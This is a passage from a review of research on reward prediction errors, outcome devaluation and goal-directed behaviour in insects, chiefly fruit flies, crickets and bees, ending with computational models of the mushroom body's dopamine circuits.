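Further experiments replaced the sugar signal with direct activation of PAM dopamine neurons. If these neurons normally subtract the expected reward (E), direct activation should bypass the subtraction and deliver the same signal every time. In simulations without E, flies chose an always-rewarded odour over a never-rewarded one only about 75% of the time, and showed no preference when the reward probabilities were 80% and 20%. Real flies with PAM activation came close to both predictions, whereas flies rewarded through their sugar-sensing neurons learned a clear preference in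 both tasks. In a repeat of the three-block experiment with PAM activation in 26 flies, matching was much weaker.

This is good evidence that the learning rule uses expected reward, but it is indirect, because the researchers did not record dopamine neurons during the task. Broad PAM activation may also repel flies while it lasts, as Lozada-Perdomo and colleagues reported, which could have lowered the flies' preference. The two kinds of activation produced similar learning in a circular arena, so it is unlikely that they simply differ in strength. That result may not rule out a brief aversion that matters only when the fly's own choice triggers the light.

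Flies also seem to store an expectation that guides where they lay eggs. They prefer surfaces with less sucrose, and will readily lay on a 200 mM surface after leaving a 500 mM one. In *An internal expectation guides Drosophila egg-laying decisions*, Vijayan, Wang and colleagues (2022) added a third surface with no sucrose. Flies that had visited this surface in about the last 30 seconds laid almost no eggs on the 200 mM surface, even though they had just left the 500 mM one, so their choice depended on more than the latest change in sucrose. The effect depended on dopamine neurons, but the experiments do not show whether flies need them to form the expectation or to act on it.

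### Blocking in crickets, bees and flies

The clearest evidence of blocking in insects comes from crickets. Terao, Matsumoto and Mizunami (2015), in *Critical evidence for the prediction error theory in associative learning*, paired a visual pattern with water four times, then paired the pattern and an odour together with water four times. The crickets showed no significant gain in preference for the odour. Crickets that had first received the pattern and the water separately did learn about the odour in the second stage. Training with the odour first also blocked learning about an added pattern.

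Blocking might also occur because the animal stops attending to a stimulus that adds no information. In the standard version of this theory, the animal loses interest only after experiencing the combination once, so learning on that first trial should be normal. However, Terao and colleagues found blocking in crickets after a single trial with the combination. The crickets still responded to the added odour with their mouthparts, so they had evidently noticed it.

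A further experiment used no second stimulus. Terao and colleagues gave crickets epinastine, a drug that blocks octopamine receptors, and paired an odour with water four times. The next day, without a new dose of the drug, another pairing produced no significant learning. Crickets that had received the drug but had been given the odour and water separately learned normally from that one pairing. Terao and colleagues conclude that the drug had stopped the crickets from learning to approach the odour but not from learning to predict water, so the water was no longer surprising the next day. This supports the view that crickets learn from prediction errors, but their reward signal appears to be octopamine, so it is weak evidence about dopamine in flies.

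Early studies also reported blocking in honeybees, but later ones with more careful controls did not reproduce it reliably. Webb reports that Young and colleagues (2011) did not find blocking with two odours in flies, and Terao and colleagues also list an earlier failure.

These failures may result more from how flies perceive mixtures than from an inability to learn from prediction errors. A fly that has learned that odour A predicts sugar may perceive A mixed with B as a new odour, so the sugar would still be surprising. *Fruit flies can learn non-elemental olfactory discriminations*, by Durrieu, Wystrach and colleagues (2020), supports this possibility. Their flies learned that a mixture had a different outcome from its two components, a task that flies had failed in earlier experiments. *Learning with reinforcement prediction errors*, by Bennett, Philippides and Nowotny (2021), also shows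 that a model circuit can learn from prediction errors without producing blocking. This can happen, for instance, if the two odours drive different output neurons, as *Predictive olfactory learning in Drosophila* proposes.

One result in flies resembles blocking. Yamada, Bushey and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical architecture of dopaminergic circuits enables second-order conditioning in Drosophila*, found that flies learned less about an odour paired with activation of their sugar-sensing neurons when it came just after another odour that already predicted this reward. Presenting the odours one after the other avoids the problem of mixtures. However, Yamada and colleagues interpret the result as showing that the order of the odours matters, and they did not design the experiment as a full test of blocking.

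### Extinction as a second memory

In flies, extinction seems to add a second memory that opposes the first, rather than reversing the original learning as in the simplest prediction-error model. For *Integration of Parallel Opposing Memories Underlies Memory Extinction* (2018), Felsenberg, Jacob and colleagues trained flies with an odour and 90-volt shocks, then presented the odour without shocks half an hour later. The flies' avoidance fell after two presentations 15 minutes apart or five presentations a minute apart, but not after two presentations a minute apart.

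When Felsenberg and colleagues silenced PAM neurons during these presentations, extinction did not occur. Silencing the PPL1 neurons that flies need for learning about shock had no effect. Flies therefore seem to learn from the absence of an expected shock in much the same way as they learn from a reward. In 2017, Felsenberg's team had found that extinguishing a memory of reward requires dopamine neurons that signal punishment.

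Recordings from output neurons showed both memories at once. Shock training weakened the odour response of an approach-favouring output neuron in the γ1 compartment, and this response was still weak after extinction. Extinction weakened the Kenyon cells' drive to the γ5β′2a output neuron, which favours avoidance. In the earlier example of odour A, where both drives start at 10 units, shock training might reduce approach to 2, for a total of −8. If extinction then cuts avoidance to 6, the total is −4. The fly avoids A less, even though its approach drive is still 2.

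A missing shock could produce a reward signal through this circuit. The γ1 neuron normally inhibits the γ5β′2a neuron, which drives avoidance. Shock training weakens the γ1 neuron's response to the odour, so the γ5β′2a neuron responds more strongly. When Felsenberg and colleagues activated a group of avoidance neurons that included γ5β′2a, dopamine neurons in γ5 became active. The trained odour could therefore trigger dopamine release that weakens the odour's ability to drive avoidance.

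On this account, the odour would trigger the same dopamine release whether or not a shock followed. If a shock did follow, it would also strengthen the original memory and offset the effect of that release. The balance between the two memories could therefore track how reliably the odour predicts shock, without any single neuron having to compare the expected shock with what happens and signal the error.

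### Dopamine neurons when an expected shock does not come

Felsenberg and colleagues expected the γ5 dopamine neurons to respond more to the odour after shock training, but could not see this in their recordings. The neurons' activity rose and fell so much on its own that the responses were hard to measure.

McCurdy and colleagues recorded 17 types of dopamine neuron in a related task. They paired one odour with shock five times and presented a second odour without shock. They then reversed the pairing, giving shock with the second odour and not the first. Only one type, PAM-β′2a, changed its response to the first odour after the reversal. That response had fallen during training and partly recovered after a single trial without shock.

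Silencing these neurons while the first odour came without shock made the flies avoid it more afterwards, and activating them had the opposite effect. These neurons are therefore a likely source of the teaching signal. But an ordinary prediction error should raise activity above its usual level when an expected shock does not arrive. McCurdy and colleagues instead observed a partial recovery in the response to the odour, which could equally reflect the odour's improving value. They argue that the increase still acts as a reward relative to the lower level after training.

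The signal appears to begin when a PPL1 punishment neuron stays inactive because no shock arrives. The PPL1 neuron then no longer weakens the input to the γ2α′1 output neuron, whose response to the odour recovers. The γ2α′1 neuron excites PAM-β′2a, and the resulting dopamine weakens the odour's input to the γ5β′2a neuron, which promotes avoidance. When McCurdy and colleagues activated the PPL1 neuron in place of the missing shock, the flies kept avoiding the odour.

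McCurdy and colleagues found no change in the γ5 dopamine neurons, including those linked to extinction, but in their task the shock moves to another odour, whereas in extinction it disappears. Timing may explain other disagreements. Rajagopalan and colleagues cite one study that found no sign of expectation in dopamine neurons when the odour and the reinforcement were separated in time, and others that did find signs of it when the two overlapped. If the expectation comes from output neurons responding to an odour, it should vanish when the odour does. A fly's dopamine neurons might then never dip in activity, as a monkey's do, when an expected reward fails to arrive some time after a cue.

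### When an odour takes the place of sugar

In *second-order conditioning*, a learned cue serves as the reward for further learning. Yamada and colleagues paired odour A with sugar for five minutes. A day later, they presented odour B for 20 seconds followed by A for 10 seconds, five times, without sugar. The flies then preferred B to another odour they had smelled on its own.

Flies learned about B especially well when the memory of A was in the α1 compartment. Yamada and colleagues traced the signal to the neuron SMP108, which responds more to A after training and causes dopamine release in other compartments. After only one round of B followed by A, the γ5β′2a avoidance neuron responded less to B. Blocking dopamine neurons in γ4, γ5 and β′2a impaired learning about B but not the flies' preference for A, so the two memories depend on partly different compartments.

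When the original reward was light activation of sugar neurons, the preference for B peaked after three sessions and then declined, whereas memory kept improving over nine sessions when an odour was paired directly with the light. The decline did not occur if the light also followed A during the later sessions. One would expect this if flies register that the reward predicted by A has stopped coming.

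### How much an expectation has to specify

These experiments make it likely that flies store a quantity that reflects past reward and use it to adjust what they learn next. This quantity is an expectation in a limited sense. In the rule that Rajagopalan and colleagues fitted, E is a running average of recent reward, with no record of whether the reward was sugar or water or which odour brought it. Second-order conditioning does not require more detail either. Yamada and colleagues note that in other animals it seems to depend on the general valence of the first cue rather than the specific features of the original reward.

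Suppose a fly that is both hungry and thirsty has learned that odour A brings sugar, and the experimenter replaces the sugar with water that the fly values equally. If the fly expects only an amount of reward, the prediction error is zero and its expectation doesn't change. If it expects sugar, the water should surprise it even though it is just as good. Matching, blocking and extinction experiments can't distinguish these two kinds of expectation when the kind of reward stays the same throughout.

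## Outcome devaluation tests in flies, crickets and bees

Outcome devaluation can help show whether an animal expects sugar in particular or only some amount of reward. Psychologists developed the method with rats. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then devalues the food away from the lever, either by letting the rat eat until it stops or by making it ill after it eats. When the rat returns to the lever, pressing no longer delivers anything. If the rat presses less than rats whose food was not devalued, it must be using something it learned about the food, because pressing has never brought it the devalued food.

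### What makes an action goal-directed

In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) defend a criterion they first proposed in 1990. Under it, an animal's action is goal-directed if it results from a belief that the action causes some outcome and a desire for that outcome, and makes sense given that belief and desire. Devaluation tests only part of this criterion, whether the action depends on the outcome's current worth. To test whether the action depends on a belief about cause and effect, the experimenter has to change what the action does.

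Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that failed the second kind of test. It had learned that a small visual signal predicted food, and it pecked at the signal. The experimenter then gave food only if the pigeon did not peck. The pigeon kept pecking, got no food and gradually stopped. Food then followed the signal again, and the pecking returned. The bird went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. Its pecking depended on whether the signal predicted food, not on the consequences of pecking.

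Pecking of this kind is a *conditioned response*, a learned response to a cue. Pressing a lever for food is a learned action, because the animal's own behaviour produces the reward. Standard odour training of flies can produce only conditioned responses, since the sugar arrives whatever the fly does.

Devaluation can still show what kind of link underlies a conditioned response. If the animal has linked the cue to the reward, its response depends on the reward's current value, whereas an animal that has linked the cue directly to the response should keep responding after devaluation. A fly that passed such a test would have more than a reflex triggered by odour A, but it would have met only half of Heyes and Dickinson's criterion.

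A negative result is harder to interpret. Heyes and Dickinson describe rats that had learned to work for sucrose solution while hungry. When the rats became thirsty instead, they changed their behaviour only if they had previously consumed the sucrose solution and food pellets while thirsty. Rats without that experience would have seemed indifferent to the outcome's worth, but they had not yet learned its worth to them when thirsty.

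### Crickets that are no longer thirsty

The most informative experiments used crickets, with water as the reward. *Development of behavioural automaticity by extended Pavlovian training in an insect* (Mizunami, Hirohata and colleagues, 2019) compared brief and extended training. *What Is Learned in Pavlovian Conditioning in Crickets?* (Mizunami, 2021) reviews the procedure and later results. The crickets went without water for three days. In each trial, an experimenter held scented filter paper near a cricket's antennae for three seconds, then put a drop of water to its mouth. Standard training was four trials, five minutes apart.

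A day after training, the experimenters let some crickets drink until they stopped. Each cricket then explored an arena with two scented containers under gauze, one with the trained odour. Crickets that were still thirsty spent more of their time exploring the trained odour than they had before training. Those that had drunk showed no significant preference for it. Control experiments indicated that drinking had not impaired the crickets' senses, movement or motivation to explore odours.

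By contrast, crickets given four trials on each of three days preferred the trained odour even after drinking their fill. This is further evidence that a full cricket can still smell, walk and explore. Twelve trials in one day, or six on each of two days, left the response at least partly sensitive to devaluation, so the change apparently depended on spreading the trials over enough time, not just on their number.

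Mizunami proposes that the odour acts through two pathways. One runs directly to the neurons that produce the response. The other activates octopamine neurons that signal the value of water, and these neurons stop firing when the cricket is no longer thirsty. If the response needed 10 units of drive, the direct pathway might supply 7 after four trials and the octopamine pathway 5. A thirsty cricket would then respond, but one that was no longer thirsty would have only 7 units and would not. After three days of training, the direct pathway might supply 11 units by itself, so the cricket would respond even when it wasn't thirsty.

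The model predicts that blocking octopamine receptors just before the test will have the same effect as letting the cricket drink, and it did. The drug abolished the response after standard training, had no effect after three days of training, and at least partly abolished the response after the two intermediate schedules. These results don't show where the two pathways are in the cricket's brain, and Mizunami presents the circuit as a conceptual model.

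Rats' lever pressing also becomes less sensitive to devaluation with long training, and psychologists call the later behaviour a *habit*. The change is a matter of degree, because goal-directed and habitual components are present both early and late. Mizunami uses the same word for crickets, but habits in rats are more closely tied to the place where training occurred. Crickets given standard training in the light responded less in the dark, while those given extended training responded equally in light and dark.

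Mizunami knew of no other animal in which longer training had made a conditioned response resistant to devaluation. *Habits in Pavlovian learning* (2026) describes such a result in rats, which learned to prefer a flavour that came with sucrose. The preference disappeared in rats that had just had sucrose if their training had been short, but not if it had been extended.

An apparent habit can also result from incomplete devaluation. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in people. In earlier studies, participants ate a food until they tired of it, and many kept pressing the key that earned it. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues instead made one of the rewards cost participants money. Most of the 107 participants then adjusted their choices, and the devaluation was more likely to have worked poorly for those who did not.

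The cricket experiments partly avoid this problem, because crickets with short and long training drank under the same rule. But if the crickets were still slightly thirsty after drinking, a much stronger memory could have produced a visible response without any change in how the odour controlled behaviour. The drug results have the same weakness if the dose blocked only some of the receptors. Comparing how strongly each cricket still wanted water with its response to the odour would help rule out this explanation.

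Thirst also affects the odour preferences that crickets learn from one another. In *Appetitive and aversive social learning with living and dead conspecifics in crickets*, crickets learned about an odour from training with another living cricket. Those that drank their fill before the test preferred the odour less than those that had no water.

### Bees and sugar that makes them ill

Researchers working with bees have tried to lower the value of the sugar itself rather than the animal's need for it. In *Toxic but Drank*, Ayestaran, Giurfa and de Brito Sanchez (2010) first trained harnessed bees to extend the proboscis to an odour by pairing it with sugar four times. After a 40-minute rest, they touched the bees' antennae with the same sugar and fed them quinine, lithium chloride or the plant toxin amygdalin. Control bees drank water. An hour and a half later, the researchers tested the bees'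 responses to the odour and the sugar.

Other bees received the sugar and the toxin at separate times, to distinguish the effects of a bad taste from those of later illness. If the toxin merely tasted bad, only the bees that received it with the sugar should have learned to respond less, whereas if it made them ill, both groups should have responded less.

Bees that had experienced sugar together with a toxin responded less than control bees to both the sugar and the odour. Ayestaran and colleagues attribute this to illness. This explanation weakens the case that the bees expected sugar, because a sick bee might extend its proboscis less to anything. The illness was serious enough to kill bees, and the researchers chose the 90-minute delay partly because survival had fallen by only 20% by then.

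Taste may still matter. *Parallel Reinforcement Pathways for Conditioned Food Aversions in the Honeybee* found that bees were more likely to reject sugar solution if it contained quinine, and were less sensitive to amygdalin. Lai and colleagues (2020), whose work Mizunami reviews, also reduced bees' response to a trained odour by pairing the sugar with quinine. Mizunami concludes that part of the response depends on the reward's current value. To rule out a general loss of appetite, researchers would need to train bees to associate each of two odours with a different food, then make them ill with only one of the foods.

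Bees may also remember how a reward changed over time. Gil, Menzel and De Marco (2008), in *Does an Insect's Unconditioned Response to Sucrose Reveal Expectations of Reward?*, gave bees rewards that increased, decreased or stayed the same. A day later, when sugar touched their antennae, the bees whose rewards had increased extended the proboscis earlier and for longer. Gil and colleagues ask whether this reflects an expectation of reward. If so, the expectation could be only about how much sugar will come. The experiment did not test whether changing the sugar's value to the bees would alter the response.

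### What a larva expects to find

Fruit fly larvae provide better evidence that insects remember the kind of reward. Gerber and Hendel (2006) trained larvae to associate an odour with sugar, then tested whether they approached the odour. They did so on plates without sugar, but not on plates with as much sugar as they had received in training. Gerber and Hendel argued that larvae approach a learned odour to find something they expect to gain, and larvae already surrounded by sugar have nothing to gain by searching for it.

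This result would make sense even if the larva expected only "something good". *Learning the specific quality of taste reinforcement in larval Drosophila* therefore used two different rewards. Larvae trained with fructose, a sugar, stopped searching if the test plate contained fructose but kept searching if it contained aspartic acid, an amino acid that also rewards them. Larvae trained with aspartic acid did the reverse. So the larvae's memories preserved some difference between the two rewards beyond how good each was.

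This partly answers the question of what an expectation has to specify, at least for larvae. But larvae could behave this way without working out what their movements will achieve. The taste of fructose on the plate could suppress any approach that depends on fructose memories, but not approach that depends on aspartic acid memories.

### Hunger, thirst and memory in adult flies

Adult flies usually act on a memory of sugar only when they are hungry. Krashes and colleagues (2009) traced this to the PPL1 dopamine neurons that reach the γ1 compartment and the adjoining stalk of the mushroom body. As Warnecke (2024) summarises in *Reward re-exposure driven memory re-evaluation in Drosophila melanogaster*, these neurons are active in fed flies and quieter in hungry ones, and low activity allows the memory to affect behaviour. When Krashes and colleagues blocked the neurons, even fed flies approached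 the trained odour, so they still had the memory.

This is an on-off control over the use of a memory, and the neuron may simply suppress learned approach in general.

Senapati and colleagues (2019) found more specific control, in which hunger and thirst can promote the use of different memories. According to Mizunami, flies responded less to an odour associated with sugar or water once they were sated with that reward. Senapati and colleagues linked this selection to leucokinin, the signalling molecule that also helps hungry flies to cross an electrified grid. In thirsty flies, leucokinin inhibits some dopamine neurons, which promotes the use of water memories. In hungry flies, it excites others, which promotes the use of sugar memories.

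The anatomy makes this possible, because the two rewards act partly through different compartments. Lee, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic analysis of mushroom body-innervating dopaminergic neuron activity in different physiological states*, summarise which PAM neurons each kind of memory requires:

| Memory | PAM neurons required |
|---|---|
| Short-term, water | γ4 |
| Short-term, sugar | β′2 and γ4 |
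| Long-term, water | β′1 |
| Long-term, sugar | α1, β1, β2 and γ5 |

Long-term memories of water and sugar use different compartments, so a thirst signal could affect one without the other. Short-term memories of both need γ4, so different cells there or an additional signal would have to keep them separate.

Lee and colleagues tested whether hunger and thirst affect 13 types of dopamine neuron when no food, water or odour is presented. Sixteen hours without water or 24 hours without food did not significantly change the neurons' activity or their amount of the enzyme needed to make dopamine. This seems to conflict with the account of the γ1 neuron. However, Lee and colleagues used a slowly accumulating marker, which could miss brief changes or changes in rhythm. Another possibility is that hunger acts mainly by changing how the neurons respond to an odour or a taste.

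A change in hunger can also alter the circuit behind a response without altering the response much. In *Hunger Recruits a Parallel Circuit Encoding Alcohol Reward*, Nunez, Sherer and colleagues (2025) trained flies to associate an odour with alcohol. Fed and hungry flies both later approached the odour, but blocking a small group of octopamine neurons during the test reduced the approach only in hungry flies. Nunez and colleagues attribute this effect to a single cell, VUMa3. In hungry flies, but not fed ones, this cell also responded more to the alcohol-paired odour than to another odour. Showing that hunger affects how a fly uses a memory is therefore not enough to show that the fly has recalculated the value of the remembered reward.

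Warnecke found an effect that looks more like devaluation of a particular reward. She trained starved flies to associate an odour with sucrose. Three hours later she gave them dry sucrose without the odour for five minutes, and she tested them three hours after that. They approached the trained odour less than flies that had received no extra sucrose. Arabinose, a sweet sugar with no food value for flies, also had this effect. Standard fly food did not, so reduced hunger is an unlikely explanation.

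The result suggests that the odour memory is still linked in some way to sweet taste. But the extra sucrose was as good as the sucrose in training. The flies may have learned that sugar also comes without the odour, which would make the odour a less useful cue for sugar. Warnecke also found that the effect depended on context and did not require the dopamine neurons whose artificial activation weakens reward memories. The result is better evidence that the memory is specific to the reward than that flies adjust their behaviour when a reward loses value.

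### How two stored values can pass a satiety test

An animal can respond to its current needs without any representation of consequences. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, show how with a model that stores a separate value for each kind of reward. For a fly that can receive food or water, the value of an odour would be

V = (m_food × V_food) + (m_water × V_water)

V_food and V_water are the amounts of food and water that the fly has learned to expect after the odour. The weights, m_food and m_water, represent the fly's current hunger and thirst. The fly updates each value with a separate prediction error, so a surprise about food does not change what it has learned about water.

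If odour A has a food value of 0.8 and a water value of 0.1, and the fly is hungry (a weight of 1) but only slightly thirsty (0.2), the weighted total is 0.8 + 0.02 = 0.82. If the fly then eats until its hunger weight falls to 0, the total drops at once to 0.02. The fly stops approaching A before it has met A and sugar together again, so it passes the satiety test. It does so without learning anything new about A or considering what would happen if it approached the odour.

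A learner that stored only the total would fail, because its value for A would still be 0.82 after the meal and would fall only after it had experienced A with unwanted sugar several times. The difference comes from storing two numbers instead of one. Neither number represents the fact that going to A causes sugar to appear.

Millidge and colleagues developed the model to explain an experiment with rats. The rats had learned that one lever signalled sweet juice and another signalled extremely salty water, which they disliked. When the experimenters induced a state like salt deprivation for the first time, the rats immediately approached the salt lever. If they had stored a separate value for salt, a sudden increase in its weight would explain the change. In the model, rats do not need to imagine the salty water or plan how to get it.

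The model also predicts that dopamine neurons should signal errors for some kinds of reward more than others. Millidge and colleagues found signs of this in one monkey, where some neurons responded more to cues for food and others to cues for juice, but they had data from only 19 neurons. The fly's reward-specific dopamine neurons fit the prediction more obviously. Mushroom body compartments could store separate values for different rewards, and hunger or thirst signals could determine how much weight each value gets.

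Much of the insect evidence is therefore ambiguous. Crickets that ignore an odour after drinking, and flies that use water memories only when thirsty, could both have separate stored values. So could the larvae, if tasting fructose temporarily reduced the weight on fructose. Such values are not the belief about an action and its outcome that Heyes and Dickinson require.

### Why poisoning is a harder test

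Devaluation by later illness lowers the value of one food without changing the animal's need for food. Suppose a hungry fly learns that odour A goes with one food and odour B with another. The foods are equally nourishing, and both odours have a food value of 0.8. The experimenter then makes the fly ill after it eats the first food, with neither odour present. Once the fly has recovered and is hungry again, it chooses between A and B.

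A fly that remembers which food goes with which odour should now avoid A and still approach B. A fly with a single weight for food cannot do this, because any change in the weight affects both odours equally. If the weight stays at 1, both odours keep a value of 0.8, and if illness reduces it to 0, both values fall to 0.

The model could still work if it had a separate value for each food and illness reduced the weight on only one. This is plausible for a few categories that evolution might have built in, such as sweet and salty, but less so for two unfamiliar flavours. A fly that learned to associate odours with arbitrary flavours, and then learned from illness that one flavour was bad, would have to connect the two lessons. The flavour's stored weight would then function much like a representation of the outcome and its current worth.

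Some of the necessary methods already exist for crickets. *Conditioned taste aversion in the cricket Gryllus bimaculatus* measured how much sucrose individual crickets drank before and after aversion training. Consumption varied so much between individuals that comparisons between groups were unreliable, and a devaluation experiment could have the same problem. Testing both odours in the same animal would help, because a cricket that was still ill or generally drank little should respond less to both.

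### Turning in flight, habits and the missing test

Even a successful poisoning test with odours would be a test of a conditioned response. In a test of goal-directed action, the fly's own behaviour has to produce the outcome. Since the early 1990s, experimenters have arranged this by attaching a fly to a device that measures its attempts to turn in flight. In one version, trying to turn left switches on a hot beam of light, and trying to turn right switches it off. Flies soon learn to keep trying to turn right, and they continue for a while after the experimenter disconnects the heat.

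Björn Brembs used such a device to study habits in 2009. His flies could avoid the heat by turning to one side, and a change in colour also showed which side was safe. After short training, they could use the colour to avoid heat even when this required a different flight behaviour. After training twice as long, they could no longer do this and had acquired a fixed tendency to turn. Flies with impaired mushroom bodies formed this tendency after short training. Brembs concluded that the mushroom body normally prevents habits from forming too early.

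The mushroom body may therefore help to keep behaviour flexible, as well as storing the value of odours. But Brembs identified habits by the flies' failure to transfer their learning, and did not change the value of the outcome. Flexible use of a colour also does not show that the early behaviour was goal-directed, because a fly could learn that the colour is bad and use any movement to escape it.

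Martin Heisenberg, who helped to develop the flight experiments, has made the strongest case that flies have outcome expectations. He argues that flies actively try out behaviours and keep those that improve their situation, which requires them to register what their own movements achieve. *Inescapable Stress Changes Walking Behavior in Flies* (2016) applies this idea to pairs of flies that received the same electric shocks, which only one fly in each pair could control by its behaviour. The two flies came to differ in how often they paused and how quickly they responded to a shock. The paper concludes that flies compare an action's outcome with the one they expect, and change how often they perform the action when the two differ.

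These experiments are good evidence that flies learn from the consequences of their actions, but a model-free learner does this too. It can store a value for turning right, compare that value with what happens and adjust it, without representing heat as the result of turning left. Such a learner could also match its choices to rewards, as Rajagopalan and colleagues found that flies do. "Outcome expectation" can mean predicting how good the result will be or predicting what the result will be, and only the second meets the criterion.

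The decisive test would give a fly two actions with different outcomes. Turning left might deliver a drop of sugar with one flavour, and turning right the same sugar with another. The experimenter would then pair one flavour with illness, away from the flight device and without letting the fly turn to obtain it. After recovering, the fly could turn again, with no sugar available and no odour or colour to distinguish the two sides. A goal-directed fly should make fewer of the turns that used to deliver the flavour paired with illness. The experimenter would need to pair different flavours with illness in different flies, so that a natural preference for one side or flavour could not explain the result.

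A second stage would test the belief about cause and effect. The experimenter could swap the flavours that the two turns deliver, or supply one flavour just as often when the fly does not turn. A fly that represents what each turn causes should adjust to either change. Extended training before devaluation would show whether turning becomes a habit, as lever pressing does in rats.

None of the fly experiments described here combines these steps. Activating reward neurons with light can't replace the flavours, because it gives the fly no food that the experimenter could later devalue. Until someone performs the test with real outcomes, the evidence supports the view that flies form reward-specific memories and that current needs control their behaviour, but not that they act in a goal-directed way.

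## Models in which dopamine carries a prediction error

None of the fly experiments so far requires the fly to know what an action causes, so it is reasonable to model the fly as a model-free learner that stores predictions of reward. Several researchers have built such models using the mushroom body's cell types to find out whether its wiring could compute a reward prediction error, and whether a circuit that learns from this error would behave like a fly.

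### The delta rule and the temporal-difference error

The *delta rule* is the equation for the learning described earlier, in which each trial corrects the prediction by a fraction of the error:

V ← V + α(r − V)

Here V is the predicted reward, r is the reward received and α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. If α is 0.3, the reward is always 1 and the fly starts with no prediction, V rises to 0.30, then 0.51, then 0.657. If several cues appear together, V is the sum of their separate predictions, and the same error corrects all of them. This version, which psychologists call the Rescorla–Wagner model, predicts blocking.

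The delta rule treats each trial as a single moment. *Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology* (2020) points out that the Rescorla–Wagner model therefore can't explain effects of timing within a trial, or second-order conditioning. *Temporal-difference learning* can, because it uses a different error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the value of the present state, V(s′) is the value of the next state, and γ is the discount on later reward. The learner adds αδ to V(s). With the new term, γV(s′), an improvement in the fly's prospects can drive learning just as a reward does.

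Suppose odour A already has a value of 1, and the fly now smells odour B followed by A, without sugar. If γ is 0.9, the change from B to A produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. With α at 0.3, B's value rises to 0.27, although the fly has received no sugar. When A ends without sugar, the error is −1 and A's value falls to 0.7. Over the next three rounds, B's value rises to 0.38 and 0.40, then falls to 0.37 because A's value keeps dropping. The flies that Yamada and colleagues trained showed a similar rise and fall, with a peak after three sessions. In the calculation, the timing of the peak depends on the values chosen for α and γ.

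When sugar does follow the odours, the error gradually moves from the sugar to the earliest cue that predicts it. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes a similar shift in the activity of mammalian dopamine neurons. That shift became the basis for the theory that dopamine signals a reward prediction error.

To calculate δ, a dopamine neuron must receive the predictions from two successive moments at the same time. Lochner and colleagues suggest that feedback from output neurons could supply them through pathways with different delays and perhaps opposite signs. For instance, the new prediction might arrive as excitation and the old one as inhibition.

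None of the three main fly models uses the temporal-difference error, and second-order conditioning alone doesn't require it. Jürgensen, Schmitt and Nawrot (2024), in *Minimal circuit motifs for second-order conditioning in the insect mushroom body*, explored small circuits in which an already trained odour activates dopamine neurons, either directly through Kenyon cells or through feedback from output neurons. In such a circuit, the trained odour could reinforce a second odour without any subtraction of the second odour's own value. If dopamine neurons tracked when, within a trial, the fly expects a reward, that would be harder to explain without the temporal-difference error.

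### A circuit that follows the delta rule

Bennett and colleagues reduce the mushroom body to two compartments. One contains an output neuron that promotes approach (activity M₊) and a dopamine neuron that responds to punishment (activity D₋). The other contains an output neuron that promotes avoidance (M₋) and a dopamine neuron that responds to reward (D₊). Each odour activates its own ten Kenyon cells, which excite all four neurons.

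The model's prediction for an odour is M₊ − M₋, so a positive difference means that the fly expects reward. Each output neuron also excites the dopamine neuron in its own compartment. If r₊ is the reward, r₋ is the punishment and c is the direct excitation from Kenyon cells, then

D₊ = c + r₊ + M₋

D₋ = c + r₋ + M₊

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives (r₊ − r₋) − (M₊ − M₋), the outcome received minus the outcome predicted. The difference between the two dopamine neurons carries the whole error, which neither neuron carries alone.

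As in the fly, dopamine acts on the synapses of active Kenyon cells. Each of these synapses onto the avoidance neuron changes by η(λ − D₊), where η is a learning rate and λ is a constant. The synapse weakens when D₊ is above λ and strengthens when D₊ is below it. Synapses onto the approach neuron follow the same rule, with D₋ in place of D₊. The constant is needed because, in an earlier version without it, reward and punishment could only weaken synapses, so both output neurons eventually fell silent and the model chose at random.

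In one of their simulations, c is 10 and λ is 11.5. Suppose both output neurons start at 1.5. Without reward, each dopamine neuron's activity is 10 + 1.5 = 11.5, so no synapse changes. A reward of 1 raises D₊ to 12.5, which is 1 above λ. If η is 0.03, each of the ten active synapses onto the avoidance neuron weakens by 0.03, and M₋ falls from 1.5 to 1.2. The prediction is now 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3. On the second trial, D₊ is 12.2 and the prediction rises to 0.51. After the third, the prediction is 0.657. The circuit therefore reproduces the delta rule with α = 0.3, although no neuron computes r − V.

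If the sugar does not arrive once the prediction has reached 1, M₋ is 0.5 and D₊ is 10.5, which is below λ, so the synapses recover and the prediction falls. The reward neuron's activity thus rises above and falls below its baseline of 11.5 in step with the prediction error, as in the feedback loop described earlier.

### A limit on predictable reward, and how to remove it

To predict a reward of 2, this circuit would have to lower M₋ from 1.5 to −0.5. But synapses from Kenyon cells excite the output neuron, and an excitatory synapse can't have a strength below zero, so M₋ stops at 0 and the prediction stops at 1.5. The reward neuron's activity stays at 12, which is 0.5 above its baseline, however often the fly receives the reward.

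The largest reward the circuit can predict is λ − c. Rewards of 2 and 3 would both produce a prediction of 1.5, so the fly would choose an odour that brings 2 as often as one that brings 3. Weaker excitation from Kenyon cells to dopamine neurons (a smaller c) would raise the limit. Bennett and colleagues note that this seems to conflict with an experiment in which blocking those synapses made flies learn less well, though the block may also have affected other inputs to the dopamine neurons.

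The limit disappears if dopamine neurons also receive inhibition. In the second version of the model, reward excites the reward neuron and inhibits the punishment neuron, and punishment does the reverse. Each output neuron still excites one dopamine neuron, but it now inhibits the other through an intermediate cell. With r as the net reward and V as the prediction M₊ − M₋, this gives

D₊ = c + (r − V)

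D₋ = c − (r − V)

Each dopamine neuron now carries the full error, one with a positive sign and the other with a negative sign. The difference between their signals changes the synapses onto both output neurons, in opposite directions. If the reward is 4 and both output neurons start at 1.5, the avoidance neuron (M₋) falls to 0 while the approach neuron (M₊) rises to 3. M₋ can go no lower, but the synapses onto M₊ keep strengthening until M₊ reaches 4 and the prediction is correct.

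In this version, dopamine neurons have no baseline activity without input from the Kenyon cells, so they can't signal an error by firing less. Only one of the two then responds to any given error, so learning slows but doesn't stop. Bennett and colleagues suggest that this could explain the 25% loss of learning in the experiment that blocked the input.

The second version requires each synapse to respond to both kinds of dopamine neuron, but most evidence suggests that each responds to only one. Bennett and colleagues tried a rule in which each synapse responds to only one kind. When they activated the model's reward neuron in place of sugar, the model formed only a weak memory, which vanished with more training. Real flies form strong, lasting memories in such experiments.

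### How well the two versions fit experiments

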